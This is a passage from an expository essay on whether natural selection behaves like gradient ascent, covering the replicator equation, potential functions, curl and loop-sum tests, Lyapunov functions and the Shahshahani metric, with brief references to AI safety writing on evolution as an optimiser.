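# Whether evolution is a gradient-like optimiser: conservative dynamics, potential functions and natural selection

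## The question and the biology it needs

Evolution by natural selection changes the make-up of a population over the generations, because some inherited variants leave more offspring than others. People often describe this as optimisation, with the population "climbing" towards higher fitness. A ball rolling down a hillside, with enough friction to stop it overshooting, keeps losing height until it comes to rest. Every point on the hill has a height, so comparing the heights of two of the ball's positions shows which came first. The question is whether an evolving population has a similar quantity, a number that depends only on its present make-up and rises whatever path evolution takes. (The ball's height falls instead, but this is only a difference of sign.) If no such number exists, "climbing" is a figure of speech, and a population could in principle evolve back to an earlier make-up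 and repeat the cycle.

Part of the recent interest in this question comes from AI safety, where writers use evolution as an example of an optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues (2019) do so in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, and *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains their paper using the example of evolution "optimizing the fitness of animals". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare natural selection with the training of AI models in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the LessWrong post *selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* tries to revise that comparison. Stephen Fowler, in *There are meaningful distinctions between evolution and other processes referred to as "optimisers"*, objected that evolution is not "conservative", a term from physics for motion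 that follows the slopes of a single fixed landscape, and so does not optimise toward anything fixed.

### Types, frequencies and fitness

A gene is a stretch of DNA that cells use to make a working molecule, usually a protein, and its position in the genome is its locus. A gene can have several versions, called alleles. An organism's genotype is the list of alleles it carries. Many bacteria are haploid, meaning they carry one copy of each gene, while humans are diploid and carry two copies of most genes, one from each parent. Some models track alleles at a single locus and others whole genotypes. The word "type" can refer to either.

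The frequency of a type is the fraction of the population that belongs to it, and the list of all the frequencies is the population's state. If 60% of the beetles in a wood are purple and 40% are pink, the state is (0.6, 0.4). Since the frequencies add up to one, the possible states of a population with two types lie along a line segment, and those of a population with three types fill a triangle. The state contains nothing about total numbers: a population that doubles in size with the same proportions has not moved. (For traits such as height, which many genes affect at once, biologists often use a list of average trait values as the state instead.)

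Fitness is the expected rate at which a type reproduces. Iglesias-Ramas, Lipani and Allen (2024), in *Population genetics*, illustrate it with beetles of two colours. Birds prefer to eat the pink ones, so each purple beetle leaves three purple beetles in the next generation, on average, and each pink beetle leaves two pink ones. A population that starts with 100 of each has 300 purple and 200 pink in the next generation, then 900 and 400 in the one after that. The frequency of purple rises from 0.5 to 0.6 to about 0.69. Selection is this shift in frequencies caused by heritable differences in reproduction. Fitnesses of 30 and 20 would have produced the same shift, which is why biologists often state fitness relative to the other types.

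Mean fitness is the average of the types' fitnesses, weighted by their frequencies. For the beetles, it rises from 2.5 to 2.6 and then to about 2.69. It rises because the beetles that birds avoid make up a growing share of the population, although no individual beetle gets better at avoiding birds.

Real differences in fitness are usually much smaller than this. Iglesias-Ramas and colleagues take 1% as typical. They find that an allele that gives this advantage only to organisms with two copies rises in frequency by about one part in a million per generation when it makes up 1% of the gene's copies in the population.

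### The replicator equation

The beetles reproduce in steps, but the theory is often easier if time runs continuously. Selection then follows the replicator equation, which Baez (2021), in *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, derives in a few lines. Let $P_i$ be the number of individuals of type $i$, and suppose that this number grows at the rate $f_i P_i$. Here $f_i$ is the fitness of type $i$, in the sense of a growth rate per individual. The frequency of the type is $p_i = P_i / \sum_j P_j$. The top of this fraction grows at the proportional rate $f_i$ and the bottom grows at the average rate, so the fraction itself grows at the difference between the two:

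$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = p_i\,(f_i - \bar f), \qquad \bar f = \sum_j p_j f_j .$$

The left-hand side is the rate of change of type $i$'s frequency, and $\bar f$ is mean fitness. The bracket is positive for a type that reproduces faster than average and negative for one that reproduces more slowly. Because of the factor $p_i$, a rare type's frequency changes slowly even when its advantage is large. A type with frequency zero stays at zero, so the equation cannot introduce a type the population lacks.

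Purple beetles triple every generation, so their growth rate is $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$. Pink beetles double, so theirs is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. With half the population of each colour, mean fitness in this sense is about 0.90. The frequency of purple therefore changes by $0.5 \times (1.10 - 0.90) = 0.10$ per generation, and that of pink by $0.5 \times (0.69 - 0.90) \approx -0.10$. One generation takes the state from (0.5, 0.5) to roughly (0.6, 0.4), which agrees with the head count above. The change slows as pink beetles become rare. When 99% of the beetles are purple, the frequency of purple rises by only 0.004 per generation.

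The derivation doesn't require constant fitnesses. Baez lets each $f_i$ depend on the numbers of every type, so the equation also covers cases such as birds learning to look for whichever colour is common. The beetle example above is the simple case, where the fitnesses stay fixed at 3 and 2.

### Mutation, recombination and drift

The replicator equation describes selection alone, and other processes also move the state. (Migration between populations is one, but it plays little part in what follows.)

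A mutation is a change in the DNA, often a copying error, that turns one type into another. For example, a single altered letter in the gene for haemoglobin causes sickle-cell anaemia in people who inherit it from both parents. Iglesias-Ramas and colleagues give a rough rate for humans of one mutation per million copies of a gene per generation. At that rate, mutation alone changes frequencies very slowly, but it is the ultimate source of every new allele.

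Recombination shuffles existing alleles. Suppose that a sexual population has two loci, A and B, and that its eggs and sperm come in only two kinds, $A_1B_1$ and $A_2B_2$, in equal numbers. Offspring that inherit one of each kind can pass on $A_1B_2$ or $A_2B_1$, combinations that neither parent gave them. If the loci lie on different chromosomes and mating is random, the next generation's eggs and sperm contain the old combinations at 3/8 each and the new ones at 1/8 each. Over later generations, all four frequencies approach 1/4, more slowly if the loci sit close together on one chromosome. The frequency of each allele stays at 1/2 throughout. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Population Genetics* (2006) points out, the frequencies of combinations can change in this way without selection, mutation, migration or drift.

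Random drift is the effect of chance in a finite population. The standard model, named after the geneticists Sewall Wright and Ronald Fisher, forms each new generation by drawing $N$ copies of a gene at random from the previous one, with replacement. The change in an allele's frequency $x$ then has a mean of zero and a variance of $x(1-x)/N$. Starting from one half, the typical change in a single generation is about 16 percentage points when $N$ is 10, and half a point when $N$ is 10,000. Without mutation, one allele eventually replaces all the others by chance. Drift also affects useful alleles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a new mutation with a considerable advantage is still more likely to disappear than to spread through the whole population. With drift, the present state determines only how probable each possible next state is.

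### Gradient ascent and Wright's landscape

Gradient ascent is a general method for finding high values of a function. The gradient of a function at a point is the list of its slopes in each direction, and (with distance measured in the ordinary way) it points in the direction of steepest increase. The method takes a small step that way, computes the gradient again at the new point, and repeats:

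$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \eta\,\nabla F(x),$$

where $F$ is the function, $\nabla F$ its gradient and $\eta$ the step size. Take $F(x) = -(x-3)^2$, which has its peak at $x = 3$, and start from $x = 0$ with a step size of 0.1. The slope at 0 is 6, so the first step leads to 0.6. The slope there is 4.8, so the second leads to 1.08, and further steps close in on 3. The steps do have to be small. With a step size of 1, the same rule jumps from 0 to 6 and back again for ever, and never gets any higher.

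Gradient descent is the same method with a minus sign, and engineers use it to train most AI models. In training, the function is the loss, a measure of the model's errors, and $x$ is the list of the model's adjustable parameters. Hubinger and colleagues call learning algorithms optimisers because these algorithms search through the space of possible parameters. A glossary to their paper, MIRI's *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced ML Systems*, defines a "local optimization process" as an optimiser that searches by local hill-climbing. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation.) The search is local because the rule uses only the slope at the present point. If the function has several peaks, the starting point determines which one the process reaches, and it may not be the highest.

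An optimiser of this kind has a function, a state, and a rule that moves the state uphill on the function. An evolving population has a state, and for selection alone the replicator equation supplies a rule. But that rule was derived from births and deaths, without using a function to be climbed, so we still have to find such a function, if one exists. Mean fitness is the obvious candidate, since it rose at every step for the beetles.

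Wright made this candidate famous. At a genetics congress in 1932 he showed an audience of non-mathematicians a contour map with peaks and valleys, on which height stood for fitness. Most later talk of evolution as hill-climbing goes back to this map, the adaptive landscape. Selection takes a population up the nearest peak, but Wright worried that a population on a low peak would be stuck there if every small change made it less fit. He wanted a mechanism by which a species could "continually find its way from lower to higher peaks" (quoted in Plutynski, *The Rise and Fall of the Adaptive Landscape*). He proposed that drift would carry some small, partly isolated groups down and across a valley. Selection would then take them up the far side, and their migrants would spread the better gene combinations. So even in Wright's own picture, drift sometimes takes populations downhill, while selection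 takes them uphill.

Wright was inconsistent about what the map showed. Plutynski notes that a point sometimes stood for a combination of genes and its height for that combination's fitness, which makes a population a scatter of points. At other times a point stood for a whole population and its height for mean fitness. Only the second version gives a height to a population's state, so that is the one to test.

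A fitness landscape is easy to draw for one locus with two alleles. Suppose mating is random and $A_1$ has frequency $p$, so that organisms with two copies of $A_1$, one copy and none occur in the proportions $p^2$, $2p(1-p)$ and $(1-p)^2$. If their fitnesses are 1.1, 0.8 and 1 respectively, mean fitness falls from 1 at $p = 0$ to 0.92 at $p = 0.4$, then rises to 1.1 at $p = 1$. The landscape has two peaks with a valley between them. A population that starts at $p = 0.3$ loses $A_1$ and finishes on the lower peak.

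Nobody can draw the map when there are many loci. Wright put the number of possible gene combinations at around $10^{1000}$ and thought an accurate picture would need thousands of dimensions. He also conceded in a letter to Fisher that extra dimensions make a continuous upward path from one point to another more likely, so a population might have fewer valleys to cross than the drawing shows.

Wright had turned the picture into a formula in which the frequency of a gene changes in proportion to the slope of mean fitness. Frank (2011), in *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem*, quotes Fisher's more basic complaint, from 1958, that the existence of a function that behaves like this is "not a general property of natural populations" and arises only in the special cases that Wright had chosen to consider.

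## What makes a process conservative, and how a potential function ranks states

Fisher objected that a function of this kind need not exist. Vector calculus has a standard test for whether one does, which starts from the rule of change. For every state, the rule gives a direction and a speed, which we can draw as an arrow that is longer where the state moves faster. Together, these arrows form a vector field. The replicator equation defines such a field, and for the beetles at (0.5, 0.5), the arrow is (0.10, −0.10).

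A potential function is a function $\varphi$ of the state whose gradient equals the arrow at every state:

$$F = \nabla \varphi .$$

A field $F$ is conservative if it is the gradient of a potential $\varphi$, which gives every state a height. A process that follows $F$ is gradient ascent on $\varphi$ with infinitely small steps. Differentiating $\varphi$ gives $F$. Finding $\varphi$ from $F$ is harder, and for most fields it is impossible because no potential exists.

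### Adding up a field along a path

Suppose you walk from one state to another along some path, which doesn't have to be a path that the process itself would take. Cut the walk into short steps. For each step, multiply its length by the part of the arrow that points along it, and count the result as negative if the arrow points against you. The line integral is the total of these products as the steps shrink to nothing. If $r(t)$ is your position at time $t$, and the walk $C$ lasts from $t=a$ to $t=b$, it is

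$$\int_C F\cdot dr = \int_a^b F(r(t))\cdot r'(t)\,dt .$$

When the arrows are the slopes of a hillside, each product is the height gained in that step, so the total is the height gained over the whole walk. This is the gradient theorem, and Strang and Herman, in *Conservative Vector Fields*, a textbook chapter, prove it in a few lines. By the chain rule, the height $\varphi(r(t))$ changes at the rate $\nabla\varphi\cdot r'(t)$, which is exactly the quantity inside the integral. Therefore

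$$\int_C \nabla\varphi\cdot dr = \varphi(\text{end}) - \varphi(\text{start}).$$

Their example is the field $(2x, 4y)$, which has the potential $x^2+2y^2$. Adding up the field's component along the straight path from (0,0) to (2,2) gives 12, the difference in potential between the two ends. Going along the x-axis to (2,0) and then straight up to (2,2) gives 4 + 8, also 12.

A conservative field's total along a path depends only on the path's endpoints, a property called path independence. Strang and Herman illustrate it with three hikers who climb from the same camp to the same summit. One goes straight up, one takes a gentle winding route, and one starts up the steep way, gives up, returns to camp and takes the gentle route. Gravity does the same total work on all three. On a walk that ends where it began, gravity's total work is zero, because the start and end are at the same height.

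The converse of the theorem also holds. If every path between the same two states gives the same total, we can build a potential by setting the height of one reference state to zero and the height of every other state to the total along any path from the reference. The gradient of this function at each state is the original arrow there. Choosing a different reference state would add the same constant to every height, so only differences in height are meaningful. Path independence is also equivalent to every closed loop having a total of zero, because two paths between the same states form a loop if you go out by one and come back by the other. A continuous field therefore has a potential exactly when every closed loop has a total of zero.

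### Two fields on a square

In the field $(y, x)$, the arrow at the point $(x,y)$ has horizontal part $y$ and vertical part $x$. One walk from (0,0) to (1,1) goes by way of (1,0). The bottom edge contributes nothing because $y$ is zero there, so the arrows have no horizontal part. On the right-hand edge, $x$ is 1, so the vertical part is 1 and the edge contributes 1, which makes the total 1. If the walk goes by way of (0,1) instead, the left-hand edge contributes nothing because $x$ is zero there, and the top edge contributes 1. The two totals must agree because the field has the potential $xy$, which is 0 at the start and 1 at the end.

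Changing one sign gives the field $(-y, x)$. The route through (1,0) gives 0 along the bottom and 1 up the side, so the total is still 1. The route through (0,1) gives 0 up the left edge and −1 along the top, where the horizontal part of the arrows points against the direction of travel, so the total is −1. No set of heights can fit this field, because (1,1) would have to be both one unit above (0,0) and one unit below it. Going out by the lower route and back by the upper one gives a loop total of 1 − (−1) = 2, and each further lap adds another 2.

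The arrows of this field run anticlockwise round the origin. Fowler's everyday example is the Lazy River, a theme-park ride in which underwater fans push water round a level, ring-shaped channel. A ball dropped into it floats round for ever. You could describe the ball as rolling downhill over any short stretch, but a channel that sloped downhill all the way round would be impossible, like M. C. Escher's waterfall.

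### A test that uses derivatives

Nobody can check every loop, but very small loops are enough in most cases. Take a tiny rectangle with its lower left corner at $(x,y)$, width $h$ and height $k$, and write $F_1$ and $F_2$ for the horizontal and vertical parts of the field. Going right and then up gives about $hF_1(x,y)+kF_2(x+h,y)$. Going up and then right gives about $kF_2(x,y)+hF_1(x,y+k)$. The difference between the two, which is the total round the rectangle, is approximately

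$$hk\left(\frac{\partial F_2}{\partial x}-\frac{\partial F_1}{\partial y}\right).$$

The bracket is the curl of the field in two dimensions. A potential requires it to be zero everywhere. With more variables, the same must hold for every pair of them. Venturi, in *Conservative and gradient systems*, a set of course notes, gives the general condition:

$$\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial x_j}=\frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i}\quad\text{for all } i \text{ and } j .$$

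In words, a small increase in variable $j$ must change the speed of variable $i$ by the same amount as an equal increase in variable $i$ changes the speed of variable $j$. The field $(y,x)$ meets this condition because both derivatives are 1. The field $(-y,x)$ does not, because its derivatives are −1 and 1. Raising $x$ speeds up $y$, but raising $y$ slows down $x$, as with prey and predators. The field's curl is 2 everywhere, so the total round a loop is twice the area inside, which agrees with the 2 we found for the unit square.

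With $n$ variables there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs to check, so two variables give one pair and ten give 45. A field picked at random will almost certainly fail the check for at least one pair, so we should expect a potential in many dimensions only when there is a specific reason for one.

The step from small loops to large ones has a catch. If you tile the inside of a large loop with tiny rectangles and add up their totals, every shared side appears twice, once in each direction, and cancels. Only the outer loop is left, so it must be zero if all the small ones are. But this requires the field to exist everywhere inside the loop. The standard counterexample is

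$$F=\left(\frac{-y}{x^2+y^2},\ \frac{x}{x^2+y^2}\right),$$

which has no value at the origin. Its curl is zero at every other point. On the circle of radius 1, however, the arrows have length 1 and point along the circle, so the total for one lap is the circumference, $2\pi$, as Math Insight's *A path-dependent vector field with zero curl* works out. The University of Maryland's *Example where curl F is zero, yet there exists no potential* explains why no potential can exist: it would have to increase all the way round and still be back at its starting value. The field does have a potential on any region that doesn't go all the way round the origin, namely the angle. It resembles the ramp in a multi-storey car park, where every short stretch has a sensible height but a full turn puts you on a different floor.

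The derivative test is therefore conclusive only on a region without holes of this kind. Such a region is called "simply connected", meaning that every loop in it can shrink to a point without leaving the region. The possible frequencies of types in a population meet this condition. For two types they form a line segment, for three a filled triangle and for four a solid tetrahedron, none of which has a hole.

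### One dimension is always safe

With a single variable there are no pairs to check, and every continuous flow on a line has a potential. If $dx/dt = f(x)$, let

$$\varphi(x)=\int_{x_0}^{x} f(s)\,ds .$$

The slope of this function $\varphi$ is $f$, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. Strang and Herman call the guaranteed existence of such a function the major difference between the one-variable theorem and the theorem for line integrals, since a continuous vector field may have no potential. Along any path of the process, $\varphi$ rises at the rate $f(x)^2$, which is positive except where the process is at rest. Venturi, in *One-dimensional dynamical systems*, uses $-\varphi$ to show that a state moving on a line can never reverse direction or return to a point it has left.

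A population with two types has a one-dimensional state, so this covers the beetles. If $p$ is the frequency of purple, the replicator equation reduces to $dp/dt = p(1-p)(f_1-f_2)$, where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the growth rates of purple and pink. Their difference is $\ln 3-\ln 2\approx 0.41$, and integrating gives

$$\varphi(p) \approx 0.41\left(\frac{p^2}{2}-\frac{p^3}{3}\right),$$

which climbs from 0 when all the beetles are pink to about 0.07 when all are purple.

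A process can have a potential even when fitness depends on the makeup of the population. Suppose that birds hunt whichever colour is common, and that the growth rate of purple minus that of pink is $1-2p$. Purple then gains when it is in the minority and loses when it is in the majority. The equation becomes $dp/dt=p(1-p)(1-2p)$, and its potential is $p^2(1-p)^2/2$, a hill with its top at $p=1/2$. The potential need not be mean fitness, because adding the same amount to both growth rates, even an amount that varies with $p$, changes mean fitness but not how the frequencies move.

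This guarantee fails on a ring, which is why the Lazy River can lack a potential even though one number describes the ball's position. The guarantee also requires a fixed rule and continuous time, because a process that moves in jumps can overshoot, as gradient ascent did with a step size of 1. Under these conditions, a population of two types cannot circle, so testing whether selection has a potential requires at least three types.

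### Heights for a finite list of types

The same question has a version without calculus, and it is the more useful one in a laboratory, where biologists compete types against each other in pairs. Write $d_{AB}$ for the fitness of A minus the fitness of B when the two compete, so that $d_{BA}=-d_{AB}$. Is there a height for each type such that every measured difference is a difference of heights? (If each new type takes over the whole population before the next one arises, the types are also the states through which the population passes, and these heights are the heights of its states.)

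The loop sum is the total of the differences round a closed chain of types. For three types it is

$$d_{AB}+d_{BC}+d_{CA}.$$

If heights $h_A$, $h_B$ and $h_C$ exist, the loop sum equals $(h_A-h_B)+(h_B-h_C)+(h_C-h_A)$, which is zero. To show the converse, set $h_C=0$, $h_B=d_{BC}$ and $h_A=d_{AB}+d_{BC}$. These heights fit the A-B and B-C comparisons by construction, and they fit the A-C comparison exactly when the loop sum is zero.

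Strang, Abbott and Thomas (2020), in *The Network HHD*, prove this for any number of competitors. (This is Alexander Strang, not Gilbert Strang, who co-wrote the textbook.) They choose just enough comparisons to link all the competitors without closing a loop, and calculate the heights from these. Each remaining comparison closes a loop with these, and the heights fit it if and only if that loop sums to zero. With ten types and every pair compared, there are 45 comparisons. Nine fix the heights, and the other 36 are tests that the data could fail. As with fields, adding the same constant to every height leaves their differences unchanged, so the paper fixes the constant by making the heights sum to zero.

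The differences in their paper are logarithms of the odds that one competitor beats another, so the heights are ratings like those chess federations use. They borrow the phrase "arbitrage free" from currency markets for the case where every loop sum is zero. If exchange rates are consistent, a trader who changes pounds into dollars, dollars into yen and yen back into pounds ends up with the original amount (ignoring fees). When the rates are inconsistent, the trader can repeat the loop and gain money each time, like the walker on the field $(-y,x)$.

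If each type has the same fitness against every opponent, all loop sums are zero. A nonzero loop sum means that a type's fitness depends on its opponent or that the measurements contain errors.

Missing comparisons play the role of holes here. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) studies how to rank films or web pages from pairwise comparisons, and also calls the list of heights a potential function. Checking the triangles is enough to show that the whole network is consistent only when every pair has been compared. The paper includes a network with missing comparisons in which every triangle is consistent but a loop through six alternatives is not. Strang and colleagues give a simpler example in which A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, each with a probability of 99%, and nobody has matched A against C or B against D. This network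 has no triangles, so checking triangles cannot reveal the inconsistent loop.

### Exact heights and consistent rankings

Suppose A has an advantage of 1 over B, B has an advantage of 1 over C, and A has an advantage of 1 over C. A ranks first, B second and C third, but no set of heights matches all three advantages, because A would have to be 2 above C and the measured difference is only 1. The sum around the loop from A to B to C and back to A is $1+1-1=1$.

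If we reverse the last comparison, so that C has an advantage of 1 over A, the loop sum becomes 3 and the ranking disappears as well. This is intransitive fitness, as in rock-paper-scissors. Jiang and colleagues point out that when all differences are 1 or −1, the absolute value of a triangle's loop sum is always 1 or 3, and only 3 indicates a cycle. Because the sum is never zero, three types measured this crudely never have exact heights, even when the ranking is perfect.

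Fitness is non-additive when some loop sum is nonzero, which rules out exact heights. It is intransitive when a chain of types, each beaten by the next, returns to its start, which rules out even a ranking. Every intransitive chain has a nonzero loop sum, because all its terms are positive. But a loop sum can be nonzero without intransitivity, as the example of A, B and C shows, so non-additivity is the weaker finding.

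The size of a loop sum doesn't reliably show whether comparisons form a consistent ranking or a cycle. Strang and colleagues give an example where A beats B 99% of the time, B beats C 99% of the time, and A beats C 51% of the time. The ranking is consistent, but the loop sum in log-odds is large, at about 4.60 + 4.60 − 0.04 = 9.15. (A potential function would require A to beat C in all but about one in 9,800 contests.) If instead A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 51% of the time, the loop sum is only 0.12, but the comparisons form a cycle. Finding out whether a ranking exists requires checking the sign of each comparison as well as the total.

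A consistent ranking of types may be enough to settle whether evolution climbs. If types can be ranked consistently by which beats which, and each type that takes over beats the one it replaces, a population cannot return to a type it has left. The stronger claim that one type's advantage over another is the difference between two fixed numbers requires exact values of the potential function.

### Two meanings of "conservative"

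The word "conservative" has a second meaning in the study of motion, nearly the opposite of Fowler's. Venturi defines a conservative system as one in which some quantity stays constant along every path. The quantity must vary from place to place, since otherwise every system would qualify. The usual example is a frictionless pendulum, which swings forever with constant total energy.

Both meanings come from mechanics. Gravity is a conservative force field, with a potential, and a body moving under gravity alone keeps its total energy. But a force sets a body's acceleration, whereas the arrows considered so far set the velocity. Shock (2021), in *Potentials*, lecture notes from the University of Cape Town, compares a frictionless hill with one of the same shape covered in honey. On the frictionless hill you speed up on the way down, cross the valley floor and roll up the far side, then back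 again. In honey your speed depends only on the slope where you are, so you creep to the bottom and stop. Shock and Venturi put a minus sign in front of the gradient, so that things move down a potential. Turning the hill upside down gives the version used here, in which they climb.

Fowler specified a ball with "a very high amount of friction", like one moving through honey. So the claim that evolution isn't conservative means that its field has no potential function, though a physicist could easily take it to mean that evolution settles down.

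The following rules of motion, for a state with two variables, show that the two properties are independent.

| Velocity $(dx/dt,\ dy/dt)$ | Potential | Quantity that stays constant | Motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(-x,\,-y)$ | $-(x^2+y^2)/2$ | none | straight to the origin, where it stops |
| $(-y,\,x)$ | none | $x^2+y^2$ | round in circles for ever |
| $(y,\,x)$ | $xy$ | $x^2-y^2$ | up a slope with no top, from almost every start |
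| $(-x-y,\ x-y)$ | none | none | in a spiral to the origin |

The entries "none" in the third column are for systems whose paths all run into the origin. If a continuous quantity stays constant along each path, it must then have the same value everywhere as at the origin, and the definition excludes this case as trivial.

The rule $(-y,x)$ is a conservative system whose field is not conservative. Some models of rock-paper-scissors competition likewise keep a quantity constant and cycle endlessly. A state that follows a conservative field cannot cycle, because it gains height at a rate equal to the square of its speed, and returning to an earlier place would mean returning to an earlier height. If the landscape has a top, the state normally settles on a peak, or, from a few special starting points, on a pass between peaks.

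### Lyapunov functions

The process in the last row of the table has no potential, because its curl is 2, but a function can still rank its states. The function $-(x^2+y^2)$ rises at the rate $2(x^2+y^2)$ along every path, so it increases as the state approaches the origin. It is weaker than a potential because the state doesn't follow its steepest ascent, which would be a straight line to the origin.

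A Lyapunov function is a function of the state that never falls along any path of the process. Venturi describes it as a generalised potential, and in those notes too the sign is the other way round. The definition is loose enough to admit useless cases. A function with the same value everywhere never falls, and neither does $x^2+y^2$ on the circling rule $(-y,x)$. A process is gradient-like if it has a Lyapunov function that rises strictly except at rest points. That is sufficient to exclude cycles, because a state that came back to where it had been would have to be higher than itself. Every process that follows a conservative field is gradient-like, and the spiral shows that some others are. (When a process lacks an obvious function of this kind, there are theorems about when one must exist.)

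The slopes of a potential give the speed and direction of change, so the potential is unique apart from an added constant. A Lyapunov function only has to put the states in the right order, so if $L$ is one, then $L^3$ and $e^L$ are too. Venturi shows that a state can't spiral around a rest point if the paired derivatives are equal. A population whose frequencies spiral in towards a balance therefore isn't following a gradient, although it may be gradient-like.

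Even an exact potential only lets us rule out some histories. If state 1 is higher than state 2, the process cannot go from state 1 to state 2, but it may not be able to go from state 2 to state 1 either. On the earlier landscape with two peaks, for instance, selection never takes a population from the lower peak to the higher one.

### A landscape that moves

Another of Fowler's reasons for saying that evolution isn't conservative is that its target is "dependent on the current state of the environment, and changes over time". But a changing target doesn't mean that there is no potential.

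Suppose a trait $x$ has a best value $c$ that shifts with the climate, and that $dx/dt=c-x$. At any moment the trait is climbing the potential $-(x-c)^2/2$, which peaks at $c$. If $c$ varies as $\sin t$, the trait eventually oscillates too, over about 71% of the range of $c$ and an eighth of a cycle behind it. The trait keeps returning to the same values, even though it has only one dimension and is moving uphill at every instant.

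The two cases behave differently when the surroundings are held fixed. If the climate stops changing, the trait goes to the current peak and stays there, whereas a process that follows $(-y,x)$ keeps circling because nothing outside it was driving the cycle. A population that loses a feature and later evolves it again could be doing either, so the recurrence alone doesn't prove that no potential exists.

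Fowler also observes that the target depends on the organisms that are evolving. The field already includes this dependence, because the state consists of the organisms' frequencies. The dependence may or may not rule out a potential function, and it didn't in the case of the birds that hunt the common colour.

Counting time as part of the state doesn't give a moving landscape a potential. Lecture notes from the Chennai Mathematical Institute describe this method, which turns any rule that changes with time into a fixed rule with one more variable. Here the enlarged state is $(x,t)$ and its velocity is $(c(t)-x,\ 1)$. A potential requires the derivative of the first component with respect to $t$, which is $c'(t)$, to equal the derivative of the second with respect to $x$, which is 0. This holds only if the climate is constant. The enlarged process does have a strictly increasing Lyapunov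 function, $t$, but it ranks states only by date.

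## Selection with fixed fitnesses climbs a potential

In the simplest case each type's fitness is a fixed number, as it was for the beetles. Their mean fitness rose, and a short calculation shows that it must do so with any number of types. If the fitnesses $f_i$ are constant, mean fitness can change only because the frequencies do, so

$$\frac{d\bar f}{dt}=\sum_i f_i\frac{dp_i}{dt}=\sum_i p_i f_i(f_i-\bar f)=\sum_i p_i(f_i-\bar f)^2 .$$

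The second step substitutes the replicator equation. The third subtracts $\bar f\sum_i p_i(f_i-\bar f)$, which is zero because deviations from an average cancel. The result is the variance in fitness, so Baez concludes that mean fitness rises at a rate equal to the variance.

The variance in fitness is never negative, and it is zero only when all the types present are equally fit, in which case their frequencies don't change. This makes selection with fixed fitnesses gradient-like, with mean fitness as its Lyapunov function, so a population can never return to a state it has left.

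Suppose a population has three types with fixed fitnesses 1, 2 and 4 (as growth rates) and frequencies 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Mean fitness is 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.9. The types differ from this mean by −0.9, 0.1 and 2.1, so the variance in fitness is 0.405 + 0.003 + 0.882 = 1.29. The replicator equation multiplies each difference by the type's frequency, so the frequencies change at the rates −0.45, 0.03 and 0.42. Weighting these rates by the fitnesses gives the rate of change of mean fitness, −0.45 + 0.06 + 1.68 = 1.29, which equals the variance.

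With separate generations, the rule needs a small correction: mean fitness, counted as offspring per individual, changes by the variance divided by the mean, according to *Cumulants, Moments and Selection* (2025). With equal numbers of purple and pink beetles, the variance is 0.25 and the mean is 2.5, so mean fitness rises by 0.1 to 2.6, which matches the head count. This change can't be negative either, so selection with fixed fitnesses never overshoots, however much the types differ.

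### Not the ordinary steepest route

So the population goes uphill, but it doesn't follow the gradient of mean fitness when distance is measured in the ordinary way. In *Riemannian Game Dynamics*, Mertikopoulos and Sandholm (2016) derive the steepest route for frequencies that must add up to one. On that route, each frequency changes at a rate equal to the type's fitness minus the plain average of all the fitnesses, which counts rare and common types equally. Here that average is 7/3, or about 2.33.

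| Type | Fitness | Frequency | Change under selection | Change under ordinary steepest ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.45 | −1.33 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.03 | −0.33 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.42 | 1.67 |

Type 2's fitness of 2 is below the plain average of the types' fitnesses but above the population's mean fitness, so ordinary steepest ascent would shrink it, while selection makes it grow at first. Type 2 peaks at about 30.1% of the population, then declines as the spread of type 3 pushes mean fitness above 2. Ordinary steepest ascent would also create type 3 in a population that had none, which selection cannot do.

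The derivative test also fails. Let $x$ and $y$ be the frequencies of types 1 and 2, so that type 3 has frequency $1-x-y$ and mean fitness is $4-3x-2y$. The replicator equation becomes

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=x(3x+2y-3),\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=y(3x+2y-2).$$

The derivative of the first rate with respect to $y$ is $2x$, which is 1.0 at this state. The derivative of the second with respect to $x$ is $3y$, which is 0.9. The two would be equal if the rates had a potential in the ordinary sense. The test also fails for the other two pairs, so it doesn't matter which frequency is left out.

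### Measuring steps by the Shahshahani metric

The steepest direction is the one that gains the most height per unit length of step, so it depends on how we measure length. For example, stretching a contour map sideways usually changes which direction is steepest according to a ruler laid on the map, even though the hill itself hasn't changed. The usual derivative test assumes ordinary length, but another measure suits frequencies better.

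Siavash Shahshahani introduced it into biology in 1979. Suppose a small step changes the frequencies by $z_1,\dots,z_n$, which add up to zero. Its squared length in the Shahshahani metric is

$$\|z\|^2=\sum_i\frac{z_i^2}{p_i}.$$

Dividing by $p_i$ gives more weight to changes in the shares of rare types. Raising a type from 1% to 2% of the population contributes 50 times as much to the squared length as raising one from 50% to 51%. This weighting is reasonable for a reproducing population, since the rare type has to double its share while the common one has to increase its share by only a fiftieth.

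Mertikopoulos and Sandholm obtain the replicator equation from this metric by setting a gain against a cost. The gain is the rate at which a step raises mean fitness, and the cost is half the step's squared length:

$$\text{maximise}\quad \sum_i f_i z_i-\frac12\sum_i\frac{z_i^2}{p_i}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i z_i=0 .$$

Setting the derivatives to zero gives $z_i=p_i(f_i-\mu)$, where $\mu$ must make the changes add up to zero. This requires $\mu=\bar f$, which gives the replicator equation. If we penalise ordinary squared length instead, the same steps give the rule in the last column of the table, $z_i=f_i-\mu$, where $\mu$ is the unweighted average of the fitnesses.

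Each rule therefore gives the steepest climb by its own measure of length. Per unit of ordinary length, mean fitness rises by 2.16 along the ordinary steepest route and by 2.09 along the route selection takes. Per unit of Shahshahani length, it rises by 1.11 along the first route and by 1.14 along the second.

The test with closed loops can use the new metric too, if we divide each type's contribution to the sum by its frequency. A step $z$ then adds

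$$\sum_i\frac{p_i(f_i-\bar f)\,z_i}{p_i}=\sum_i f_i z_i ,$$

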